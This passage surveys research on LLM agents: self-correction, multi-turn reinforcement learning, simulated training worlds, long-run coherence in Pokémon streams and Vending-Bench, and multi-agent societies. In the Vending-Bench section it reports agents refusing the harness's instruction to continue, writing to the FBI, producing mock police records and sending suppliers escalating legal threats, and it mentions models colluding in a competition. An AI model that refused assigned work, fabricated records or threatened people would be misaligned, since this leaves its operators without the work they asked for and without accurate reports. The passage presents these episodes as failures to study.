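*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) objected that Reflexion and a similar method had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. A correct first answer is then never revised, so revision cannot lower the score. The objection applies to Reflexion's HotPotQA result, but not to its programming results, where the model wrote the tests, or to its rule for stopping ALFWorld attempts.

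They tested the effect by running up to two rounds of critique and revision, with and without the answer key. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Model and questions | First answer | Stops when the key says "correct" | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
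| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The prompt was probably partly responsible for the collapse on common-sense questions. The questions were multiple choice with plausible wrong options, and asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems may have pushed it towards another option. But Huang and colleagues tried several other prompts on two further models, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answer. They also pointed out that revision uses extra model calls. On school mathematics, three copies of a model that debated and produced nine responses in all reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

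Does a model fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't use it? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. He defined the "blind spot" as

```
1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)
```

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that models without reasoning training could recover from errors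 inserted into their reasoning.

But inserted errors may be unusually easy to fix. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. He attributes the blind spot to training data. The examples used to train chat models typically contain almost no phrases like "wait" or "hold on", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens.

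Newer models do better, especially when they can check an answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers without outside help. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. But on a multiple-choice reasoning test, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

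These results narrow Huang and colleagues' objection but don't remove it. Gemini's Pro models improved a little on every benchmark, so revision no longer generally makes answers worse. But Stav and colleagues compared revised answers with a single first answer, not with a vote among answers from the same number of model calls, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

An outside signal isn't always enough for a model to correct its mistakes either. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with rules a program could check, such as an exact word count. After each draft the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a small Qwen model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%.

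A bad first draft does not fully explain the weaker models' failures. Starting from the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76.2% of cases and the larger Qwen3 14B in 17.1%. In failed runs, the model often repeated an earlier draft exactly. Deleting the earlier conversation helped some models stop repeating drafts but did not reliably help them finish. Accurate feedback on a simple textual rule is therefore almost always sufficient for the best models, but not for many smaller ones, even when the feedback gives the exact number of words to cut.

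### Rewards for whole attempts

In reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, an agent acts for many turns and a program scores the result. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, give the calculation for attempt i with reward Rᵢ:

```
advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)
```

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about +1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. Training then makes the words of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. Every word in an attempt shares the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a successful attempt gets as much credit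 as the decisive one.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after multi-turn reinforcement learning. They put both versions in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained version chose better in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake, a grid game, and 46.8% in a coding task.

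They then inserted a wrong action just before the choice. The trained version now did better in 65.7% of FrozenLake situations and 67.3% of coding situations. It went on to finish 51.3% of the FrozenLake games and 38.5% of the coding tasks, while the original finished 38.6% and 22.9%. In these two tasks, training had mainly improved what the agent did after a failure.

Recovery uses up turns, so the benefit shrank, and sometimes became a loss, when the agent had few of them. Varying the number of turns during training made the agent less dependent on having many. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose while the quality of single steps fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues see a risk when an action can't be undone, as in a financial transaction.

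Dong and colleagues trained agents on more realistic failures. They collected 177,700 replies from software tools, including 24,510 errors, and inserted similar errors into 557 simulated tool environments. When an attempt goes wrong, the harness restores the environment to the moment before the first mistake, shows the model a rule for recovering and lets it continue. If the model succeeds, the harness adds the continuation to the training examples but deletes the rule. The model therefore learns to recover without seeing the rule, so the lesson is stored in its weights rather than in the prompt, where Reflexion would keep it. A further stage of reinforcement learning also includes faulty tool replies.

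### Early experience: learning from what happened next

Many environments provide no reliable reward. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from recordings of an expert. In each recorded situation, the model proposes several other actions, and the harness carries them out and saves what happens next without scoring it.

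The researchers turn the saved outcomes into training examples in two ways. In the first, the model learns to predict the next state s′ from the present state s and the action a, by minimising −log p(s′ | s, a) over all the outcomes. It then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In the second, the model sees the results of its own action and the expert's, and explains why the expert's was better. With a $20 budget, for example, it might explain that the expert's $15 shirt fits the budget and the $30 alternative doesn't. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

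With Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates in five of the eight environments were as follows, in per cent.

| Environment | Prompting only | Imitating the expert | Predicting outcomes | Explaining outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

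In the main comparison, both methods beat imitation in every environment with all three models, though sometimes by less than a point. In another test, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. Training on these explanations reduced WebShop success to 25.0%, far below plain imitation. The gains therefore seem to depend on seeing those outcomes, not just on the extra reasoning.

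The method works without rewards but still needs an expert. The explanations are based on the assumption that the expert chose best, although when Zhang and colleagues sampled many alternatives, some also worked. In the three environments where they then trained agents further with reinforcement learning, agents that had first learned by this method reached higher scores than those that had only imitated the expert.

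### Worlds generated by another model

Training can require thousands of attempts, and real websites are slow and hard to reset. *EnvACE* (2026) distinguishes fixed executable environments, new executable ones that researchers generate automatically, and environments in which a language model makes up the responses. *Agent World Model* (2026) uses automatic generation to build 1,000 everyday scenarios from code and databases. If an agent cancels a booking in one of these, the database records the cancellation, so a program can check it later.

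A language model can also simulate the world by predicting the next observation from the agent's action. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) describes such a model, which looks up similar past episodes before it predicts and also generates harder versions of useful tasks.

*From Word to World* (2025) tested how faithful such simulations are. According to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state in ALFWorld with 77% accuracy after three examples. Two much smaller models exceeded 99% after training on records of the real environment, but reached about 70% in TextWorld, a set of text adventures. If errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step would complete about 74% of 30-step episodes without an error.

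Many errors may be harmless, so the researchers also ran the simulated action sequences in the real environment. In the structured worlds, the sequences succeeded at least 90% as often as actions chosen through direct interaction. For the simulated shop, the figure averaged about 70%, but it rose to nearly 100% when the simulation began with real observations. A model probably can't guess a shop's stock, even if it has learned how shopping sites behave.

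When a model simulates the environment, the agent again has no outside signal to correct its mistakes. Dong and colleagues warn that the model can hallucinate feedback. The agent may then get a reward for an action that would fail in the real environment, and training will make that action more likely.

### Learning that outlasts the episode

When GPT-4 replaced the acacia axe with a wooden one, it adapted within an episode. The correction lasted beyond that episode only if the harness stored the program. This kind of adaptation alone can make an agent succeed more often at the end of a run than at the start.

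Researchers can test for lasting learning by ending the episode, clearing the context and putting the agent in a new world with tasks it hasn't attempted. They then compare its performance with and without its stored lessons or programs. If its advantage over an untrained agent disappears without them, the learning was in those files; if the advantage remains, it was in the weights. Reflexion's main experiments can't distinguish these cases because the agent retried the same tasks.

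Wang and colleagues came close to this test with Voyager. They emptied the character's inventory, generated a new Minecraft world and set four new tasks, with three attempts at each. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but needed 26 to 36 rounds. The stored programs mostly made Voyager faster, and GPT-4 could do nearly all the tasks without them. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts by itself and succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library, so some of what Voyager had learned worked in a different agent.

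A model trained with early experience passed a version of the test with no stored files. On ALFWorld tasks outside the training distribution, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.3% of the time after imitation and 78.1% after also learning to predict outcomes. The improvement was in the weights, but it came from a single training period that ended before the test. An agent that kept updating its weights would also need retesting on its old tasks, because new training can overwrite earlier skills.

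## Long runs: whether an agent stays on course

An attempt at an ALFWorld chore ends within a few dozen steps, and the harness then resets the world, undoing the agent's mistakes. An agent that plays a long game or runs a business gets no such reset, so an early mistake can still affect what it does weeks later.

Coherence over a long run means keeping a goal, a correct picture of the situation and a workable plan across thousands of steps. This differs from skill at single steps. An agent that chooses well 999 times in 1,000 will still make about two mistakes in 2,000 steps. They do little harm if the agent notices them, but if it records one as a fact, it may base many later decisions on that mistake.

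### Pokémon

Pokémon Red and Blue are two nearly identical games from the 1990s. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, wins eight badges and finally beats a group of champions called the Elite Four. Children finish these games, and PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* puts the main story at about 26 hours.

David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red* in early 2025. He told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude handles work over a very long period (*Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*). Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, then built a similar stream for Gemini, and a GPT version followed. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares the three harnesses as they stood in mid-2025.

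| Stream | What the model received | Tools | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Screenshot, location, walkable tiles, the team's condition | Pathfinder | Summaries and a knowledge base in files |
| Gemini | Screenshot, positions of objects, properties of each tile | Pathfinding helper model, code, tools it wrote itself | Notepad, map markers, a map of explored areas |
| GPT | Screenshot, location, the team's condition, money, tile colours | Buttons, a small map it built itself | Goal tracker and notepad |

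Claude's harness also once had a second copy of Claude that reviewed the player's actions and tried to keep it from getting stuck. The agents relied heavily on the text in these prompts. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Zhang removed all images from the prompts for one part of the game, and the agent did roughly as well.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after 106,505 steps and 813 hours, and a second run took 406.5 hours. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, and GPT-5.1 finished the longer Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a December 2025 post by a regular viewer of the stream, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had taken 48,854 steps without finishing the game. The step counts can't be used to rank the models because the projects had no common definition of a step.

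The same post describes a gym whose entrance lies behind a small tree that the player has to cut down. Opus 4.5 spent about 8,000 steps over four days circling the building, looking for a gap and trying to cut through the roof. It then left to play another part of the game. When it came back, more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once.

A sequel from May 2026, *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, reports that Opus 4.5 needed a key card that was lying on the ground in an office tower, but kept dismissing items on the ground as worthless. It repeatedly searched the tower's floors for just over 50,000 steps before it picked up the card, while everything before the tower had taken 29,000. A mansion with switches and barriers then took 112,000 steps, partly because the model kept writing down wrong conclusions about what the switches did.

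Gemini's errors were similar. Once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though Google's report calls this observation anecdotal. False statements also got into the list of goals that the model kept. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's description of the result, a model "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals". One such goal was to find the Tea, an item that exists in a remake of the game but not in the original. Gemini had probably picked this up from text about the remake, and it kept pursuing the goal because it was on the list. Similar false records also led Gemini to let its whole team faint instead of trying to walk out, so that the game would move it to a healing centre, even though this loses half the player's money.

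Some stalls had more to do with vision than with coherence. Late in Red, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches, and Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, both got stuck there. The sequel says they couldn't see the switches. A reader replied that Opus 4.6 did see them but dismissed them as decoration. According to the reader, it had once written down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its files.

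### Pokémon results by late 2026

Opus 4.6 took better notes than an earlier model did. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares the two after the same number of steps. The earlier model had recorded facts, such as that a certain caterpillar is poisonous. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures. One entry advised throwing out unneeded items before entering a dungeon, because the bag holds only 20.

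Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026. By then, Gemini had finished Blue again, this time without the map and puzzle-solving helpers of its earlier runs, though it could still write its own pathfinding code. Anthropic later reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed FireRed, the remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". Strands Agents quotes this claim in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. If the description is accurate, the model worked from screenshots alone, without the location and tile data that the 2025 runs used.

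Finishing is therefore no longer a demanding test for the best models, but they still differ in speed. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in Blue after 160,021 frames, about 45 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames. Kimi K3 did not get past the opening errands.

### A simulated vending machine

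Success at Pokémon depends on coherence, but also on vision, navigation and what the model has read in walkthroughs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, instead uses a long job made of easy tasks. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers by web search, orders by email, sets prices and sends a helper agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a program computes daily sales from prices, weekday, season and weather.

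A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The harness shows the model the last 30,000 tokens of history and gives it a notepad and two searchable stores. The score is the agent's final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person had a single five-hour session.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean days until sales stopped |
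|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of session) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Sonnet's results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In its best run, it tracked the daily sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends, a pattern the human never noticed. In its worst, it sold nothing. Its net worth grew in only three of its five runs.

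A full context window doesn't explain the breakdowns well. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window had filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000. When the daily fee was removed, it sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day.

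### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most failures began when the agent treated goods as delivered on the morning of the date given in the supplier's email, although they could arrive later that day. The helper agent then reported that there was nothing to stock, a problem that waiting a few hours would have solved.

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days, and Backlund and Petersson print enough of it to follow the error:

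1. The agent tries to stock goods that haven't arrived, and gets errors.
2. It misremembers the bankruptcy rule as ten days without sales. The real rule is ten days without paying the fee.
3. At message 190 it searches for an emergency contact. At message 193 it writes to an executive team that doesn't exist, warning of imminent collapse.
4. At message 245 it announces that the business is closing. The simulation has no such action, so the machine stays open and the $2 fee continues.
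5. The agent now treats the closure as a fact, which turns the fee into an unauthorised charge. It reports the charge at message 311 and writes to the FBI about "automated cyber financial crime" at message 359.
6. The harness sends its standard reminder to continue the mission. At message 391 the agent refuses, on the grounds that the business is dead and only crimes are occurring.
7. By message 411 it is producing mock police records. They list $476 as still "under attack", enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. The run ends at message 1,076 with an empty reply.

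Each step follows fairly sensibly from the one before. If the business really had closed, continued charges would be a reason to complain. The agent could check its inventory and balance for evidence against its story, but its recent history consisted increasingly of its own announcements that the business was finished. The harness kept feeding those announcements back to it, so the false belief could persist without being saved in a notepad.

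Other models broke down in different ways. In one run, o3-mini began to describe its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, over goods that had in fact arrived. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but hundreds of messages later it reread an old delivery email, noticed the date and tried to stock the machine again.

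### The successor

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries among its additions, and gives the headline score as an average over five runs. According to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the starting money, fee and bankruptcy rule are unchanged, but a run now takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and the score is the final bank balance.

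Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in a version with competing machines, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That is far above anything in the first study, but it is a poor measure of progress because this version had rivals, a longer run and different rules. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy in the single-player version would earn about $63,000 in the year. An agent can earn less than that because it bargains badly, even if it never loses track of what it is doing. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, notes that it is generally hard to tell from final outcomes why agents succeed or fail.

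### Model or harness?

Zhang asked viewers not to conclude that Gemini was the better model because it finished Blue before Claude finished Red. On his page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he wrote that the two models had different tools and received different information, and that he had occasionally intervened in the first run while still developing the harness. It is also hard to separate the model's ability from its setup in the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra.

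Let S(m, h) be the average score of model m in harness h. Researchers can measure two differences:

```
effect of changing the model   = S(m₂, h) − S(m₁, h)
effect of changing the harness = S(m, h₂) − S(m, h₁)
```

Neither difference measures how much of a success is due to the model, because each can depend on what the researchers held fixed. Karten and colleagues report that leading models with no harness completed effectively 0% of the task of playing Pokémon Emerald as far as the first gym. Changing the model would make almost no difference without a harness, but it makes a large difference with a good one.

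Five models played the game with the same harness, which included pathfinding, a knowledge base and helper models for battles and self-criticism. Gemini 3 Flash reached the end in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, depending on the run. An average human took 1 hour 22 minutes. The game kept running while the models reasoned, so their times depend on how quickly they responded as well as how good their decisions were.

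Karten and colleagues also held the models fixed and changed the harness. Models that succeeded in the researchers' own harness lost track of their progress in the programming harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, even with access to game tools. In separate Pokémon battles, a harness with a search procedure raised the expected win rate of Gemma3-1B, a very small model, from 29% to 53%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 71% without one. Both results favour a harness that the researchers built, but the effects are large.

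A harness can also contain its designer's plan for the game. In the competition that Karten and colleagues ran, the fastest entry that used a language model as the player took 1 hour 29 minutes. Its designer had divided the route into seven phases, written instructions for each and left the pathfinding to a conventional algorithm. The overall winner took 40 minutes and used small neural networks as the player. A language model had split the task into subgoals in advance and written a program for each, with a test of whether the subgoal was complete. The networks were trained on those programs and then by reinforcement learning. The list of subgoals did much to keep them on course, so they had little need to keep track of the whole task.

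*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argues that Claude's stream is the best test of progress in the models because its harness gives less help. That's a good reason to prefer it to the early Gemini runs, but the harness has changed over time. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and let the model queue more button presses in a single step. Opus 4.7 took fewer steps than Opus 4.6 to get equally far, but a reader of the sequel suspected that it had pressed more buttons. Other changes had weakened the harness, such as removing the second Claude that criticised the first. Nobody has run the older models in the newer version.

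### What a single run can show

A public run can show that something is possible. Opus 4.7's victory shows that it could finish Pokémon Red with the harness it had, and Opus 4.5's 8,000 steps around the gym show that it could miss an obvious obstacle for days. Unlike a table of scores, a full transcript can also show how an error spread.

Single runs are much weaker evidence for comparisons. Opus 4.6 reached the boulder puzzles after about 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 took about 200,000 over the stages for which the sequel gives figures. The gap is large enough that Opus 4.6 was probably better. But Opus 4.5 lost most of those steps in two buildings, and it got out of one of them when it happened to pick up a card it had ignored. With one run each, we can't tell how much of the gap was luck.

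Measuring a success rate, a model's reliability or the effect of a new tool takes repeated trials in an unchanged harness. Judged on a single vending run, Sonnet could have seemed a capable manager or a hopeless one, depending on whether that run was its best or its shortest. Even five runs can miss a serious fault. An agent with a 20% chance of breaking down in each run has about a one-in-three chance of getting through five runs without a breakdown (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

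## Populations: what arises when many agents interact

The vending and Pokémon agents worked mostly alone, so researchers could trace a mistake through one transcript. In a population, one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt, so a plan, a joke or a false belief can spread. The group may then settle into a pattern that researchers can't explain from any single transcript.

Researchers call such patterns emergent, often loosely. On a stricter definition, a group's pattern is emergent if nobody wrote it into the prompts and no single agent would produce it alone. Suppose half the agents in a village become farmers and the other half become miners. The division is emergent if some agents take up mining because they see that others already farm. It isn't emergent if the prompts assign those jobs, or if each agent, running by itself, would pick one of the two at random.

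A pattern among language-model agents has three possible sources. The designers may have put it into the prompts, the starting memories or the rules of the world. The model may have learned it as a habit from human text, which contains a great deal about villages, elections and parties. Or it may come from the interaction itself. These sources can combine. For example, it takes two agents to exchange greetings, but the model learned the custom from human text.

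### The Valentine's Day party

The best-known example comes from Smallville, the 2023 town of 25 characters. Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café from 5 to 7 p.m. They gave another character, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus. At the start, only Isabella knew about the party.

Over the next two game days, Isabella invited people she met, and Maria helped her decorate and asked Klaus to come. Park and colleagues then interviewed all the characters and checked their answers against their memory streams. Thirteen of the 25, including Isabella, knew about the party. Five of the twelve she had invited came. Three of the others said they had something else to do, and four had shown interest but never added the party to their plans for the day.

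The researchers supplied the idea of the party. Decorating a café and inviting a crush are standard parts of Valentine's Day stories, so the model could probably have produced them without a group of interacting agents. The interaction determined how the news spread and how many people it reached. This is a modest group-level result from a single run. Park and colleagues also planted the news that Sam Moore was running for mayor in one character, but it reached only eight. News of the party may have spread further because Isabella had reasons to invite people, or by chance.

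### Project Sid

In *Project Sid* (2024), Ahn, Becker and colleagues at Altera, a company that built AI agents, moved the idea to Minecraft and to much larger groups. Each agent ran about ten modules in parallel, including memory, speech and social awareness, and a controller made the main decisions. Runs with over 1,000 agents overloaded the game server, so the largest run they analysed had 500.

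In one experiment, 30 agents had identical personalities and the same goal, to survive and create an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent chose a subgoal after reading summaries of what the others were doing. GPT-4o later inferred each agent's job from its recent subgoals. The villages had farmers, miners, guards and engineers, and most agents kept their jobs. When the researchers removed the social-awareness module, agents kept changing jobs and resembled one another much more. This is fairly good evidence that interaction led the agents to take different jobs.

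The prompt and the model's knowledge of villages explain much of which jobs appeared, and interaction between the agents explains how they divided those jobs. The agents started with memories of where to find farmland, a pasture and a cave full of ore. The prompt also told them to keep their subgoal until they had accomplished it, which favours lasting jobs. When the researchers asked for a military society instead, some agents became scouts and strategists, and when they asked for an artistic village, some became curators.

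A second experiment gave 25 agents a tax law. At regular intervals they had to put 20% of their belongings into a shared chest, and they paid that much on average, although the simulation had no police. Three more agents campaigned for higher or lower taxes. Halfway through, the agents voted on amendments, and an election manager rewrote the law. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the tax rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%.

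The new rate came from the printed prompt for an anti-tax campaigner, which describes 20% as far too high and proposes 5–10%. The prompt affected other agents' payments through conversation and a vote. When the researchers held the law fixed despite the same campaigning, payments stayed constant, so the campaign worked by changing the law. Among agents without the social, goal and grounding modules, payments rose whichever side was campaigning. The researchers ran each condition four times.

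The results on culture are much weaker because they come from one run. Twenty of its 500 agents were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and their prompts told them to convert others. The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Converts could not revert, so the count could only rise. An agent that declined an invitation to the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a convert if it used the church's name. The results show that the religion's vocabulary spread across the map, but not that agents adopted the religion.

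In the same run, agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about ecology and those in Clearwater about pranks. This difference between the towns might reflect local culture, or it might come from the agents' starting memories, which all included the towns' names and described Woodhaven as lying in a forest. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot show how a society would come up with democracy or money for the first time, because the models learned from human knowledge.

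### TerraLingua

In Smallville and Project Sid, the agents kept most of their knowledge in their own memories. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world in which agents die but their writing remains.

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around. A run starts with 20 agents, each with 50 units of energy and at most 100 steps to live. Agents use one unit of energy per step and regain energy by stepping onto food, which can spoil before they reach it. In the standard version, food is scarce and grows only in certain areas. Agents can give energy to a neighbour or take it from one. They can also use energy to produce a child, which inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's personality, a list of numbers for traits such as openness and dominance. Because no agent lives past 100 steps, a population lasts only if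 its members keep reproducing. A run ends after 3,000 steps or when all the agents have died.

At each step an agent takes one action, may send a message to agents in view, and writes a short memory for its next prompt. It can also leave an artifact, a named text of up to 500 tokens, in its cell. Other agents who enter the cell can read the artifact, edit it, destroy it or carry it away. An artifact can last indefinitely, so its readers may be born long after its writer has died. All the agents ran on the same fixed model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so anything a later generation knew about an earlier one had to come through artifacts, messages or the memories of living agents.

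Some artifacts were useful. One agent left path markers to find its way, and others later used them to find food. Agents also merged earlier notes into a survival guide and then extended it. Late in one run, a notice ordered all beings to report to position (0,6), and about a hundred steps later other notes called for independence from such mandates.

Like Agent0, each agent always sees itself at (0,0), so "report to (0,6)" identifies the intended place only for a reader standing where the notice was written. Such a notice may not coordinate anyone even if it is worded like a law, which is a reason to be careful about reading it as politics.

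### What each condition changed

The researchers ran eight versions of the world, five times each. The table gives the averages for six of them.

| Version | Difference from the standard world | Steps the population lasted | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Long Memory | Prompts include the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| No Motivation | Prompts give only the rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
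| Creative | Prompts urge agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
| Inert | Agents can write artifacts but never see them | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Abundance | Food is plentiful and evenly spread, and prompts include the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |

One of the two remaining versions removed the agents' personality traits, and the other made agents spend 10 units of energy for each artifact. Removing the traits did not change the average complexity of the artifacts, as scored by a combination of measures such as rare words and sentence structure. The energy requirement lowered the complexity, and the populations died out early.

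The Creative agents wrote the most and hardly foraged or reproduced. Their populations lasted about one full lifetime, so they died out at roughly the same time as their founders.

The Core prompt includes a passage stating that agents have no set goal and may "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight" or do anything else. Removing this passage cut the number of artifacts per agent by more than half, so a good deal of the writing was a response to the prompt. The researchers also had a language model trace which artifacts drew on earlier ones. The longest chain of artifacts shrank less, from an average of 175 links in Core to 152 without the passage.

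Inert, in which agents could not read the artifacts, is the most informative version because it tests whether the artifacts themselves matter. Its longest chains averaged only 51, even though its populations lived longer and so had more time to build them. Its agents also took energy from one another far more often than in any other version. Shared texts therefore seem to have supported both accumulation and cooperation. But chains of 51 are still odd if agents could not read the artifacts. Some links may have formed through messages or an agent's own memory. Others may be similar texts from the same model, in which case some of the links in Core are probably spurious too.

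Groups in Abundance showed the most aggression and dominance, which the researchers attribute to agents defending territory when they no longer had to struggle for food. Abundance differs from Core in two ways, so Long Memory, which has the same long prompts as Abundance but scarce food, is the better comparison for the effect of food. Populations died out sooner in Abundance than in Long Memory. The researchers suspect that longer prompts overloaded the agents in both versions, but that can't explain the difference between them.

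### Controls that separate the sources

Researchers can use different controls to test whether a pattern comes from interaction, the prompt or a model's habits. Disrupting only the interaction should weaken a pattern that comes from interaction. Changing the prompt should change a pattern that comes from the prompt, and changing the model may change one that comes from the model's habits.

| Control | What it tests | Use in Project Sid and TerraLingua |
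|---|---|---|
| No communication | Whether the pattern needs any exchange between agents | Project Sid came close by removing social awareness |
| Shuffled messages | Whether it matters who said what, and when | Neither |
| Removed artifacts | Whether lasting texts sustain the pattern | TerraLingua, in Inert |
| Altered prompts | Whether the designers suggested it | Both |
| Different base models | Whether it reflects one model's habits | Project Sid, but only for collecting items alone |

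Shuffling gives each agent a real message that was meant for someone else or sent at another time. The agent still reads the same amount of text in the same style, but the text no longer fits its situation. If villages still divided up the work after shuffling, the agents would not be responding to their actual neighbours.

The same technique would help with Inert. Hiding the artifacts also shortened the agents' prompts, which the researchers think probably helped the populations survive. Agents that read artifacts from an unrelated run would have as much to read, but nothing from their own predecessors.

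Comparing models matters because all the agents in a population may share one model's habits. The TerraLingua agents were rarely hostile, which the researchers attribute to training that rewards models for being helpful. They added traits for honesty and dominance to counteract this effect. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the agents' model in any of their eight versions. Masumori and Ikegami ran several models in their grid of hungry agents, so such a comparison is practical at least on a small scale.

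### When a model labels the behaviour of models

One TerraLingua run can produce thousands of artifacts, far more than a person could read closely. The researchers therefore used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, as an "AI Anthropologist" that worked from the logs and did not influence the agents.

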